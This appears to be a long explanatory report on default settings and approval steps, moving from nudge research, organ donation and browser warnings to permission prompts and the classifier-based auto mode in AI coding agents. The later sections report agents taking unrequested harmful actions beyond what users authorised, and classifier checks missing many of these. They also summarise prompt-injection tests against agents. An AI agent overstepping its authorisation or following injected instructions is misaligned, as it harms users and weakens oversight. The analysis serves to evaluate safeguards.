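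The Record's *Hacker use of Microsoft macros plummeted after default block* (2022) reports that Microsoft reversed its decision to block macros in July 2022 after customers complained, then reinstated the block later that month. This could have been a better test, since a surge in macro attacks while the block was lifted would have been evidence that removing an obstacle increases attacks. But the reversal was brief, and Proofpoint's figures end in June, before the reversal.

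## Default settings

When Microsoft blocked macros in files from the internet, it changed a default, the setting that applies when the user chooses nothing. People who needed a macro could still unblock the file. Even when a setting takes only seconds to change, the default often determines what most people do, including people who express a clear preference when asked.

### Why people keep the default

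*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) discusses three explanations for why people keep defaults. Keeping a default takes less effort than changing it. People may also read it as advice, assuming that whoever chose it thought it was best for them. And they tend to treat the default as something they already have, so giving it up feels like a loss.

Effort can't fully explain why defaults affect people's choices. In a 2003 study, Johnson and Goldstein asked 161 people online to imagine that they had just moved to a new state and had to confirm or change their status as an organ donor. Everyone could switch with a single mouse click, yet only 42 per cent of those who started as non-donors chose to be donors, compared with 82 per cent of those who started as donors. In a third group, which had to choose without a default, 79 per cent agreed to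 donate, so the difference came mainly from the non-donor default holding people back.

The choice was hypothetical, but the experiment bears on whether defaults can be used as evidence about effort. If switching options takes one click and the default still shifts the result by 40 percentage points, most of that shift must come from something other than the effort of clicking.

### How large is the effect?

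In the classic field study, Madrian and Shea (2001) examined a large US company that had started enrolling new employees in its retirement savings plan automatically. Employees could still opt out. Fifteen months after the change, participation had risen by 48 percentage points among new employees and by 11 points across the company, according to an early paper by Choi, Laibson and colleagues.

Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 datasets, covering 73,675 people, that compared an opt-out default with an opt-in one. They measured the effect as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups divided by the standard deviation. For yes-or-no choices they used a version based on the shares p₁ and p₂ that chose the option:

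d = 2 arcsin(√p₁) − 2 arcsin(√p₂).

The average effect size was 0.68, equivalent to a default raising the share of people who choose an option from one third to two thirds. In the 38 datasets with yes-or-no choices, defaults raised that share by an average of 27 percentage points.

The 58 results varied widely. Forty-six were positive and statistically significant, ten were not significant, and in two the default backfired. Almost none of this variation was sampling error. Defaults worked better for consumer purchases and probably worse for environmental choices, but most of the variation remained unexplained. Someone planning a new default therefore can't assume it will change what 27 per cent of users choose.

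To find out which explanation mattered most, two coders rated how strongly each study's design would trigger effort, implied advice and the sense of already having the option. Defaults had larger effects where implied advice and the sense of already having the option were rated stronger, but the effort rating made no difference. This is only weak evidence against the small-obstacles view, because the studies hardly varied how difficult it was to opt out. That difficulty varies much more in real policies. Chile, for instance, went from letting people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box to requiring a notarised statement.

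*A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* provides evidence to the contrary. It pools experiments that removed or added friction and sorts them by the mental process they targeted. Changes to effort had the largest average effect of the six types, at d = 0.52. Removing friction and adding it had similar effects overall (0.29 and 0.26), which gives some support for using evidence about added obstacles to predict the effect of removing them. However, the effects behind these averages vary hugely, and the averages are open to the main objection to this whole field.

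### The dispute over publication bias

Researchers are more likely to write up an experiment that worked, so a pooled average will be too high, however many studies it includes.

The dispute began in 2022, when Mertens and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 447 effects of "nudges" and found an average effect of 0.43. Nudges, such as defaults and reminders, are small changes to how a choice is presented that leave every option open. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the data in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, using a method that averages over several models of publication bias, and estimated an effect of 0.04. If half of people would make a choice anyway, an effect of 0.43 would raise that share to 71 per cent, while an effect of 0.04 would raise it to 52 per cent.

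The evidence for defaults is stronger than that headline suggests. Mertens and colleagues classed defaults as "structure" nudges, along with changes to effort. Correcting for bias cut this group's average effect from 0.58 to 0.12, with a range of 0 to 0.43. The evidence was then almost evenly balanced between some average effect and none. When Maier and colleagues used only the most precise result from each study, the estimate was 0.23, and the data favoured an effect by about three to one. For nudges that only give information, the corrected average was zero under both methods.

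Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) disputes the estimate that the average effect is near zero. About 91 per cent of the published effects were positive. The correction behind the estimate assumes that true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve, so if their average is near zero, nearly half of all nudges must backfire and most of those failures must have gone unpublished. A model in which most nudges do a little good and a few do a lot fits the data equally well. Replication Index calculates that even in the model Maier and colleagues used, the nudges that work have an average effect of 0.26. This shows that some nudges work, but it doesn't predict how an untested one will perform, because an average of only positive effects is always positive.

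Joe, Leif and Uri (2022) doubt that an average of such different things means anything. For *Meaningless Means #1*, a post on the statistics blog Data Colada, they looked up the most extreme studies in the collection. The largest effect on food choices came from a study in which a cafeteria served bigger portions of pasta and customers ate more of it. One of that study's researchers replied that it had nothing to do with nudging. The bloggers count organ donor defaults among the effects that are obviously real. They also suspect a bias in the opposite direction, because few researchers will bother to publish another demonstration of something everyone knows. Jachimowicz and colleagues found a hint of this when their check for missing studies suggested that the missing results were larger than average, although such checks are unreliable when studies differ so much.

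Government trials avoid selective publication. DellaVigna and Linos (2020), in *RCTs to Scale*, obtained the complete records of two US units that test nudges for public agencies. Across 126 trials with 23 million people, the average nudge raised take-up by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in a sample of academic papers. In the version published in 2022, they attribute about 70 per cent of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples.

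DellaVigna and Linos left default changes out of the comparison that people often cite against defaults. The units had run only one trial that included a default change, and most of their nudges were reworded letters and emails. The trials are a good reason to distrust large effects from small published experiments, but they aren't direct evidence of what happens when a company changes a setting for everybody.

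Overall, the evidence supports a weaker claim than the 2019 average does. Defaults usually move choices in the intended direction, sometimes by a great deal, but nobody can tell from a pooled figure how large the effect will be.

### Choices and outcomes

These studies measured whether people ticked a box, joined a plan or picked an option. Harm depends on what happens afterwards, and the effect of a default on that can be much smaller.

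Retirement saving is the best-measured case. Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller than We Thought?*, studied nine US firms that introduced automatic enrolment, automatic yearly increases in contributions, or both. They compared 62,430 employees hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before. Under the assumptions of early research, the policies would have appeared to raise saving by 2.6 per cent of income. When they tracked the savings for longer, the estimate was 0.6 per cent.

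Several things reduced the effect. Employees who had not been enrolled automatically tended to join or raise their contributions later, so part of the early gap was a difference in timing. In a larger sample of 21 plans, only 43 per cent of people accepted automatic increases on the first date, and 29 per cent by the third, whereas early researchers had assumed 85 per cent would. Many employees left before they had earned the right to keep their employer's contributions. People who changed jobs cashed out 42 per cent of their balances. Nine firms are a small sample, but Choi and colleagues cite much larger datasets in which cash-outs and forfeited contributions are also common.

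If most users would have switched on a convenient feature within two years anyway, making it the default adds two years of extra use and any accidents that come with it, but hardly changes the long-run level of use.

The gap between choice and outcome is even wider in organ donation. Johnson and Goldstein found that in European countries where people had to opt in, between 4 and 28 per cent were registered as willing donors. Where people had to opt out, at least 86 per cent counted as willing, and in most countries over 99 per cent. But after adjusting for hospital infrastructure, education and religion, they found that opt-out countries had only 16 per cent more actual donations from people who had died (16.4 per million inhabitants, compared with 14.1).

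Even that may be too high, because countries that choose an opt-out law may differ in other ways. Following countries that switch is a better test. *Crowding-out effects of opt-out defaults* (Güntürkün, Studte and colleagues, 2025) compared six countries that moved to opt-out between 2000 and 2023 with 18 that kept opt-in. The table gives the estimated change in yearly donors per million inhabitants.

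| Country | Year of switch | Deceased donors | Living donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 2005 | +5.2 | −4.9 (not significant) |
| Slovakia | 2005 | −0.7 (not significant) | −3.8 (not significant) |
| Wales | 2015 | +4.9 | −3.6 (not significant) |
| England | 2020 | −3.3 | −7.4 |
| Netherlands | 2020 | +1.6 (not significant) | −2.2 |
| Scotland | 2021 | −0.6 (not significant) | −5.6 |
| Average | | +1.2 (not significant) | −4.6 |

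On average, the switch to an opt-out system brought no clear gain in deceased organ donors and a 29 per cent fall in living ones. Güntürkün and colleagues attribute the fall to people thinking there were already enough organs, a belief that was more common under an opt-out system in their further surveys and experiments. If they are right, the switch displaced a good deed, and δ is well above 1.

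The three countries with a significant fall in living donors all switched during the COVID-19 pandemic, when hospitals postponed planned operations, which gives some reason to doubt that the switch caused the fall. The pandemic also affected the comparison countries, but it may not have disrupted their hospitals in the same way. The estimates for the three earlier switches are also negative, but each is too uncertain to distinguish from no effect.

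There is less doubt that registered consent overstates the effect of opt-out on donations. According to the Max Planck Society's *Organ donation*, a study of Argentina, Chile, Sweden, Uruguay and Wales found no increase in deceased donation after they switched to opt-out. *Does changing defaults save lives* (2019) is more favourable to presumed consent, but it also treats the law as one of many factors and stresses investment in the hospital services that recover and transplant organs.

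The main reason for the gap is that other people still have to agree. All six countries began with "soft" laws that let relatives refuse. *Process evaluation of specialist nurse implementation of a soft opt-out organ donation* reports on the first 18 months in Wales. The law presumed consent in 46 cases, but consent to donation was given in only 28 of them (61 per cent). A stated wish carries more weight. Kessler and Roth (2025) cite figures from New England, where people register by opting in. Among potential donors who were brain-dead, hospitals recovered organs 33 to 44 percentage points more often if the person had registered. Part of that difference may reflect families who favour donation anyway. Still, relatives can learn much more about what the person wanted from a registration than from an unchanged default.

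When a default might cause harm, it helps to count the decisions made between the setting and the harm. There are several for retirement savings and organ donation, but none for many software settings.

### Security settings

Two-step verification requires a second proof of identity, such as a tap on a phone, after the user enters a password. Google had offered it for years, yet in 2018 one of its engineers said that fewer than one in ten active accounts used it. In 2021 Google began turning it on automatically. In February 2022 it announced that it had enrolled more than 150 million people and that compromised accounts among them had fallen by half.

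In this case, the default affected the outcome almost directly. Once the setting was on, a thief with a stolen password faced a second barrier, even if the account's owner had never thought about security.

The enrolled accounts were not typical, however. Google started with people who already had a suitable backup, such as a recovery phone number, because anyone else might have been locked out. Those people were probably more active and easier to protect than the owners of half-forgotten accounts. The halving appears to compare the same accounts before and after, so this selection doesn't invalidate it, but the result may not apply to other accounts. Google's announcement also gave no control group, so a general decline in account theft could explain some of the drop. Thieves may also have turned to accounts without the second step, much as Dutch car thieves turned to older cars. The halving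 covers only protected accounts, so the net effect on account theft is unknown.

Factory passwords are an example of a default setting that led to harm. In 2016 the malware Mirai took over hundreds of thousands of cameras, routers and video recorders by trying about 60 common combinations of factory username and password. Its operators used the devices for denial-of-service attacks. Owners could have prevented this on many of the devices by changing the password, although some models did not allow it. Few had any reason to try, because their devices still worked and the attacks hit other people. Owners who didn't know their device had a password would not have looked for a way to change it.

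Legislators responded by regulating default passwords instead of educating device owners. Since 2020, California has required connected devices that allow logins from outside the home network to come with a unique password or make the user set one before first use. Britain banned universal factory passwords on consumer devices in April 2024. The effect of these laws on infections is hard to isolate because old devices stay in use for years and attackers have other ways in. The Reaper botnet, discovered in 2017, spread through software flaws instead of passwords.

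### What agents do unless told otherwise

For an AI agent, the most important default is which actions it may take without asking, and this varies by product. In 2025, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code asked by default before it edited a file or ran a command that could change something. OpenAI's Codex could edit files and run commands without asking in a folder with version control, which keeps earlier copies of files, but it needed approval to work outside the folder or use the internet. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, which operates a browser, asked before consequential steps such as a purchase. Makers revise these settings often, and Anthropic has since added an "auto mode" to Claude Code that approves many actions without asking the user.

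Organisations can take the choice away from individual users. Claude Code, for example, reads a settings file that an administrator controls and users cannot override. The administrator can use it to forbid particular commands or to disable the mode that skips every permission prompt. As with the laws on factory passwords, one informed person decides for many who would not have considered the question. If the administrator approves too much, however, the excess permissions apply to all of those users.

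The three explanations for default effects all apply to agents. Changing the setting takes effort, especially for people who don't know it exists. A default that lets the agent act alone also suggests that its maker considers this safe. Finally, someone who has never seen an approval step will find it a nuisance when one is added, while someone used to it may hesitate to give it up.

Defaults of this kind should affect accidents far more than misuse. Someone who wants an agent to do harm unattended has a reason to look for the setting and will usually find it in a minute. The default affects users who have no such reason, many of whom have never considered what the agent could delete.

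A default setting can change how often people use a feature much more than it changes how often accidents happen. As an invented example, suppose that people run a million sessions a month with an agent. If letting the agent act without approval is off by default, users turn it on for 5 per cent of sessions. If it is on by default, they leave it on for 90 per cent. Suppose also that there is one accident in every 10,000 sessions with approval and three in every 10,000 without. Changing the default from off to on would then multiply the number of sessions without approval by 18, while accidents would rise from 110 to 280 a month, or about 2.5 times.

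- With the default off, there are 95 accidents in sessions with approval and 15 in sessions without it, 110 in all.
- With the default on, there are 10 and 270, or 280 in all.

The share of sessions without approval rises 18-fold, but accidents rise only about 2.5-fold, because accidents were already happening in sessions with approval.

That calculation assumes that everyone is equally careful, which is unlikely. People who change the settings to give an agent more freedom may also keep backups and run it on a separate machine. If people who accepted the default have five accidents per 10,000 unapproved sessions instead of three, the total is 450, about four times the original figure. A developer who measured accidents only among volunteers before changing the default would miss this difference. To measure it, the developer would have to give the new default to a random selection of new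 users and count accidents in both groups, including among people who never opened the settings page.

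## Warnings and permission prompts

In the last example, we assumed that an agent causes three times as many accidents when nobody has to approve its actions. That can only be right if people look at what they approve. If they have learned to click "yes" without reading, a developer could remove the approval step and save them time without making the product more dangerous. Security researchers have studied how people respond to such steps since the 1990s, mostly in encryption software and web browsers. In 2026 Anthropic published figures on how people respond to them in its coding agent, Claude Code.

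### Security that people cannot operate

Some protections fail because they take too much effort to use. In *Why Johnny Can't Encrypt* (1999), Whitten and Tygar gave 12 experienced email users 90 minutes with PGP 5.0, an encryption program with a graphical interface. Each played a political campaign coordinator who had to sign and encrypt the candidate's itinerary and email it to five colleagues. Only four signed and encrypted it correctly, according to a later study of the program by Sheng, Hyland and Koranda. Three sent the itinerary unencrypted by mistake, and one of them seemed to think the program had encrypted it automatically.

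PGP could protect the message, but using it took more effort and understanding than most participants could manage. An easier program would probably have caused fewer leaks. When judging whether it is dangerous to remove effort, it therefore helps to ask first whether that effort prevents harm or makes a protection harder to use.

### Browser warnings

Browsers show a full-page warning when a site is on a list of sites that spread malware or trick people into giving away passwords (phishing). They also show one when they can't confirm a site's identity from its certificate. A certificate error may mean someone is intercepting the connection, but often the site's owner has just set up the certificate badly.

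*Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) reports how people responded to 25.4 million of these warnings in Chrome and Firefox. The table gives the share of warnings that people clicked through to reach the site.

| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate error | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Earlier laboratory studies had suggested that most people ignore browser warnings. In real use, most people heeded five of these six.

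The number of clicks seemed to matter little. Getting past Chrome's malware and phishing warnings took two clicks and getting past Firefox's took one, yet Chrome users went ahead more often. Firefox's certificate warning took three clicks, and 84 per cent of the people who made the first two also made the third. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people decide once, when they see a warning, and that another click doesn't lead them to reconsider. The two browsers have different users, which could have hidden an effect of the extra click. But the result fits the threshold model, in which an extra second of effort should stop very few people who already want to visit a site.

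Part of the gap between the two certificate warnings comes from how people's choices were counted. Firefox remembered a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome asked again on every visit. Someone who turned back from one faulty site and visited a second one nine times would have clicked through one of two warnings in Firefox and nine of ten in Chrome, despite taking the same risks.

Google later redesigned Chrome's certificate warning, and Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, in *Improving SSL Warnings*, tested the new version on users of pre-release versions of Chrome. The old warning gave the safe and risky choices equal prominence. The new one had simpler text, a bright blue button for going back, and a link marked "Advanced" that hid the option to continue. The share of warnings that people obeyed rose from 30.9 to 58.3 per cent. With the new text in the old design, it was 32.1 per cent,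 so the layout accounted for nearly all of the gain. After Google released the new warning to everyone, the share rose from 37 to 62 per cent, and it was still 61 per cent several months later.

People obeyed the new warning without understanding it much better. In a survey, Felt and colleagues asked what might happen to someone who ignored the warning while checking email, and offered two answers. With the new text, 49 per cent chose the right answer, compared with 38 per cent with the old text and the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

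The new layout hid the link, which added a click and also showed users which choice Google recommended. Felt and colleagues estimated the effect of such extra steps at 2 to 15 per cent, so the click probably accounted for the smaller part of the 27-point gain. Like the default settings in the previous section, the warning seems to have worked mainly as advice.

### Getting used to a warning

Habituation means paying less attention to something the more often you see it. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues) reports that, in brain scans, activity in the areas that process vision dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning and kept falling with each repetition. It fell less when the warning looked different each time.

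Behaviour is better evidence of worse decisions than a drop in brain activity, which could simply mean that something familiar takes less work to recognise. In a three-week field experiment with permission warnings, described in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) found that people heeded the warnings substantially less as the weeks went by, but those whose warnings kept changing appearance remained more careful.

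Akhawe and Felt saw signs of the same effect in Chrome. People clicked through the most common certificate error 82 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for expired certificates, and they decided faster when they saw the common error. That error may have appeared mostly on unimportant sites, although Akhawe and Felt think the Firefox data make this explanation less likely.

The redesigned Chrome warning, however, kept its effect for months. Most users saw it once a month or less, whereas a coding agent that asks permission before every command can prompt the same person dozens of times in an afternoon.

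### Effort that deters and effort that makes people look

An obstacle to misuse can work without making people think about what they're doing. The vDOS customers who didn't switch to Bitcoin, for example, didn't need to.

Accidents differ from deliberate misuse because the user isn't trying to cause harm and so has no reason to give up when a permission prompt appears. They want the agent to finish the task and will readily click to approve. The prompt prevents an accident only if it makes them notice that something is wrong. One sign of this is that they refuse dangerous requests more often than safe ones. If they refuse both equally often, the prompt is blocking actions regardless of how dangerous they are.

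People can tell necessary actions from unrequested ones when the prompt is clear. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people who didn't work in software supervised a simulated assistant for an imaginary day. The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were needed for its tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Each prompt described the action in plain language. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 per cent of the unrequested ones but only about 6 per cent of the necessary ones. They also allowed some unrequested actions more often than others. Of 34 people, 30 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only seven let it post publicly that they were travelling.

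In a second group, a model approved eight of the safe actions itself, so participants saw 10 prompts instead of 18. They blocked 53.9 per cent of the unrequested actions. Seeing fewer prompts didn't make people noticeably more careful, although 18 may be too few to tire anyone.

The third group wrote their own rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action. They blocked only about 40 per cent. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the assistant asked, they approved two thirds of the unrequested actions. Perhaps writing the rules made them feel they had already dealt with the danger, but there is no way to confirm this from the study. Yan also recruited some of the third group later, without random assignment, and all three groups were using imaginary money and messages.

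Prompts from coding agents are often much harder to judge, because they tend to show the command instead of what it will do to the user's files. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. The paper examines 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and finds that the user's review played a part in 105. In 80 of these the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (a few reports involved both). These reports illustrate how prompts fail, but they can't be used to estimate the failure rate because nobody reports the cases in which a prompt worked.

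### What Claude Code users approve

Users approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gave the figure as 93 per cent in March 2026.

That rate alone doesn't prove that people have stopped reading, since Anthropic concedes that most of the prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

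Claude Code can also present a plan before it starts work, and users reject 39 per cent of those plans. They will often do so just because they want the job done another way, so the figure doesn't measure how often they catch mistakes. But it does show that they are willing to say no. A plan describes the whole task while the user is still thinking about what they want, whereas a permission prompt interrupts them later about one command among dozens.

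Reviewing can become a habit even when it involves reading. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed people who review code that AI agents submit to open-source projects. The reviewers approved 30.1 per cent of submissions in their early reviews and 36.8 per cent in their later ones, and they put less effort into comments. The rise persisted when Yu and colleagues adjusted for the date, which suggests that improvement in the agents' code doesn't fully explain it. Approval of code written by people fell over the same period. Yu and colleagues think habituation under a growing workload best fits these results.

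A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips all permission prompts. Anthropic also found that 62 per cent of users had at some point used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. By June 2026 nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allow any Python program to run, and such a program can do almost anything to the user's files. Prompts that appear too often can therefore leave people with less protection than prompts that appear rarely, because people switch them off.

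*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, attributes repeated approvals partly to fatigue and pressure to deliver, so approving without looking is not always a sign of trust. The study warns developers not to treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference. Some people who stop approving each action still supervise the agent. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often, but also interrupted the agent more often.

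### How auto mode works

Anthropic's response was auto mode, in which a classifier (a model that sorts things into categories) decides in the user's place which actions to allow and which to block. In the version Anthropic described in March, some actions skip the classifier, including reading files and editing them inside the project folder. It checks everything else, such as shell commands and requests to websites. The classifier is given the user's requests and the agent's planned action, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to approve something.

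If the classifier blocks an action, the agent has to look for a safer way to continue or ask the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Auto mode became the default on three of Anthropic's plans in August 2026 and for interactive sessions on every plan by November, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

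The check has two stages, and in combining them Anthropic traded some safety for convenience. The first stage is quick and errs on the side of blocking. On its own it would have blocked 8.5 per cent of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic staff, nearly all of them harmless. A slower second stage reconsiders whatever the first one flags, which cut the false blocks to 0.4 per cent but also let through more of the dangerous actions. In a test on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than an employee wanted, the first stage alone missed 6.6 per cent, and the two stages together missed 17 per cent.

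With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed change to the code) hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

### The trial with 1,053 testers

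To compare the classifier with people, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to work with Claude Code in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. At some point in each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. The dangerous command did not run, even if the tester approved it.

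The testers refused 143 of these commands, or 13.6 per cent. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. Anthropic also reports that testers approved 800 commands that the classifier blocked, and refused six that the classifier allowed. The other figures in the table are calculated from these by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
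| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If every command had needed approval from both, the two together would have stopped

(137 + 800 + 6) / 1,053 = 943 / 1,053 ≈ 89.6 per cent.

Adding a person to the classifier raises the catch rate by only about half a percentage point. One reason is that the testers refused only 5 per cent of the commands that the classifier missed, compared with about 15 per cent of those it blocked.

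Combining the classifier with user approval can also be worse than using the classifier alone. If users could overrule every block, and approved as readily as these testers did, the combination would have caught only the 137 commands (13 per cent) that both the classifier and the testers stopped. This is a worst case, because an agent often finds another way after a block, and people may pay more attention to a rare question than to the fiftieth routine one. Anthropic has also made some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside address, impossible to approve without leaving auto mode or running the command by hand.

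The testers caught about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed level. This looks like habituation, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Those who had got through 50 prompts before seeing theirs may have been faster and less careful from the start.

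Even early in a session, though, the testers missed 83 per cent, and prompts they had not yet seen can't have tired them. They may have brought the habit from other work, failed to understand the commands, or not cared about a project that wasn't theirs. Asking less often would help only with misses caused by repetition.

### How far to trust the comparison

Anthropic ran the study to support a change to its own product, and no outside group has repeated it. The study doesn't report how many different commands the 1,053 prompts contained. If there were only a few, the 89 per cent is less certain than the number of testers suggests. It also gives no rate of false alarms, which matters because a classifier that blocked everything would have caught every dangerous command. The 0.4 per cent from March makes it unlikely that the classifier worked this way, but that figure comes from an earlier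 test on different actions.

The artificial setting probably made people look less careful than they are. Akhawe and Felt describe an experiment in which 57 people saw a certificate warning while logging in to a bank. Overall, 53 per cent clicked through, but only 36 per cent of those using their own passwords did. In another study they discuss, more than 40 per cent of participants said being in a laboratory had influenced them to click through, because they felt safe or wanted to finish the task. Anthropic's testers likewise had none of their own code or data at risk.

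Even if people working on their own projects caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers, they would catch 41 per cent, less than half the classifier's rate. Someone who reads every command carefully may catch more than the classifier. In March, Anthropic called auto mode "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure", and in August it still advised people to review such changes themselves. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps doesn't keep them safe, but points out that the classifier still missed 11 per cent.

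Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded the harm in each from 0 to 10, where 7 meant harm such as deleting rows from a live database. Harmful actions at level 7 or above that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 per cent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode.

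These percentages cover only flagged sessions. The rate of harm across all sessions in each mode would be its percentage multiplied by the share of its sessions that were flagged, which Anthropic hasn't published. If 1 per cent of manual sessions and 3 per cent of auto mode sessions were flagged, for example, serious unrequested harm would have occurred in 6.3 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 7.2 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions. Auto mode would have the higher rate of harm whenever its sessions were flagged more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones.

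The users had also chosen their mode, because auto mode was not yet the default. People who turned it on may have worked on less delicate projects or had better backups. They may also have given Claude longer and riskier jobs, which would make auto mode look worse than it is. The sessions are useful because they involved real harm, but the trial is better evidence about which check catches more.

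### Limits that nobody has stated

The trial used commands that were clearly dangerous. Many accidents involve ordinary commands aimed at the wrong thing, and automatic checks do much worse on those. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 tasks with deliberately vague instructions. That spring's version of auto mode let through 81 per cent of the actions that went beyond what the user was supposed to have authorised. This was partly because the agent could often do the same damage by editing a file in the project folder, and the classifier doesn't check those edits. The classifier also missed 70 per cent of the unauthorised actions that it did check.

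In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested newer versions of three agents on the same tasks. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose. The benchmark allows the agent to delete only the user's own files. Claude Code's checker approved 54 per cent of the forbidden actions submitted to it, Qwen Code's 80 per cent and Codex's 93 per cent. All three did badly at refusing dangerous requests more often than safe ones. For example, Claude Code's blocked 46 per cent of the forbidden actions and 37 per cent of the permitted ones, a difference that could easily be chance.

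More capable models didn't reliably help, because the checkers lacked the information they needed. Of 143 forbidden actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. Yang and colleagues then added to each request a sentence stating what the agent was allowed to touch. With this sentence, the checkers missed 8 to 26 per cent of the same actions and blocked fewer permitted ones. When the agents repeated the tasks from the beginning with the sentence included, they proposed no forbidden actions in 384 runs.

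These rates come from tasks that researchers made vague on purpose, so they don't describe everyday use. No one has tested people on these tasks either. A user who knows which files belong to a colleague might catch some mistakes that a classifier can't, if the prompt shows whose files they are.

Writing the extra sentence takes effort, but like reviewing a plan, it happens once, before the work starts, and makes the user think about what they want. It also leaves fewer mistakes for later checks to catch. However, Yang and colleagues took their sentences from the benchmark's own answers, so the sentences were always complete. Real users will sometimes forget to include the rule that matters.

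### Replacing a check and removing it

Auto mode makes Claude Code easier to use, but it replaces one check with another, so the tester trial doesn't show that a developer can safely remove a check without replacing it. Judging by the trial's figures, the danger depends on which check is removed. The testers let through 910 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, so removing their prompts without a replacement would have let through 16 per cent more. The classifier let through 116, so switching it off would have let through nine times as many.

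The 16 per cent figure applies only to people as inattentive as the testers. A careful user who catches four in five dangerous commands would let through five times as many without the prompts. The figure is also right only if the agent proposes as many dangerous commands as before, and people who no longer have to approve anything may give the agent more work.

One published test included agents with no check on their actions. Anthropic commissioned the firm Trajectory Labs to study prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that an agent will read. The firm tried each of 72 attacks ten times. Attacks on OpenAI's Codex, running the model GPT-5.6 Sol, succeeded in 19 per cent of attempts when the agent had full access and in 6 per cent when an automatic reviewer checked its actions. No attempt succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Without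 permission checks, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was 0.09 per cent.

On those attacks, removing the check would have tripled the number of successful attacks on one agent and made almost no difference to the other, because the Claude models mostly resisted the hidden instructions by themselves. But the attacks had been developed against an older Claude model, and a real attacker could adapt them to a newer one. Willison wants more independent confirmation, and describes an attack that auto mode might not stop, in which the agent follows the instructions for some third-party software and runs an ordinary-looking command that downloads a malicious program.

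Auto mode could help most in sessions that started with every prompt switched off, because they had no checks. But the new default doesn't override a setting that users have already chosen, though some of them may see a one-time offer to switch. People who chose to run Claude Code with no checks may therefore still be doing so.

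## How ease of use spreads a technology, and what that does to accidents

A permission check affects how many of an agent's mistakes get through. The number of accidents also depends on how many people use the agent, how often, and for what kind of work. All of these can change when the agent becomes easier to use.

### Why easier products spread faster

In *Diffusion of Innovations*, first published in 1962, the sociologist Everett Rogers compared studies of how new seeds, medicines and machines had spread. Rogers thought five features of an innovation affected how quickly people adopted it, and two of them concern effort. Complexity, or how hard people think something is to understand and use, slows adoption. Trialability, or how far they can try it on a small scale before committing, speeds it up. A farmer can try a new seed by planting one row, but a combine harvester is harder to try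 on a small scale.

Fred Davis tested a similar idea on office software in 1989, in two studies with a total of 152 people. He asked them how useful and how easy to use they found certain programs, and how much they used them or expected to. Ease of use correlated with use at 0.45 in the first study and 0.59 in the second. The correlations for usefulness were higher, at 0.63 and 0.85, and ease of use added little to the prediction of use once Davis accounted for usefulness. He suggested that ease matters mostly because it makes a program more useful, in which case making a useless program easier to use would do little to spread it.

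Frank Bass's 1969 model describes how adoption builds up over time. If F is the share of eventual users who have already adopted a product, then

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F).

The last factor, 1 − F, is the share of eventual users who have not yet joined. They join at a rate p on their own, plus a rate qF because of the people who already use the product. Suppose a million people will eventually use a product, q is 0.4 per year, and a simpler sign-up form doubles p from 0.01 to 0.02.

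| Years after launch | Users if p = 0.01 | Users if p = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12,200 | 24,300 |
| 5 | 142,000 | 254,000 |
| 10 | 591,000 | 758,000 |
| 15 | 919,000 | 963,000 |

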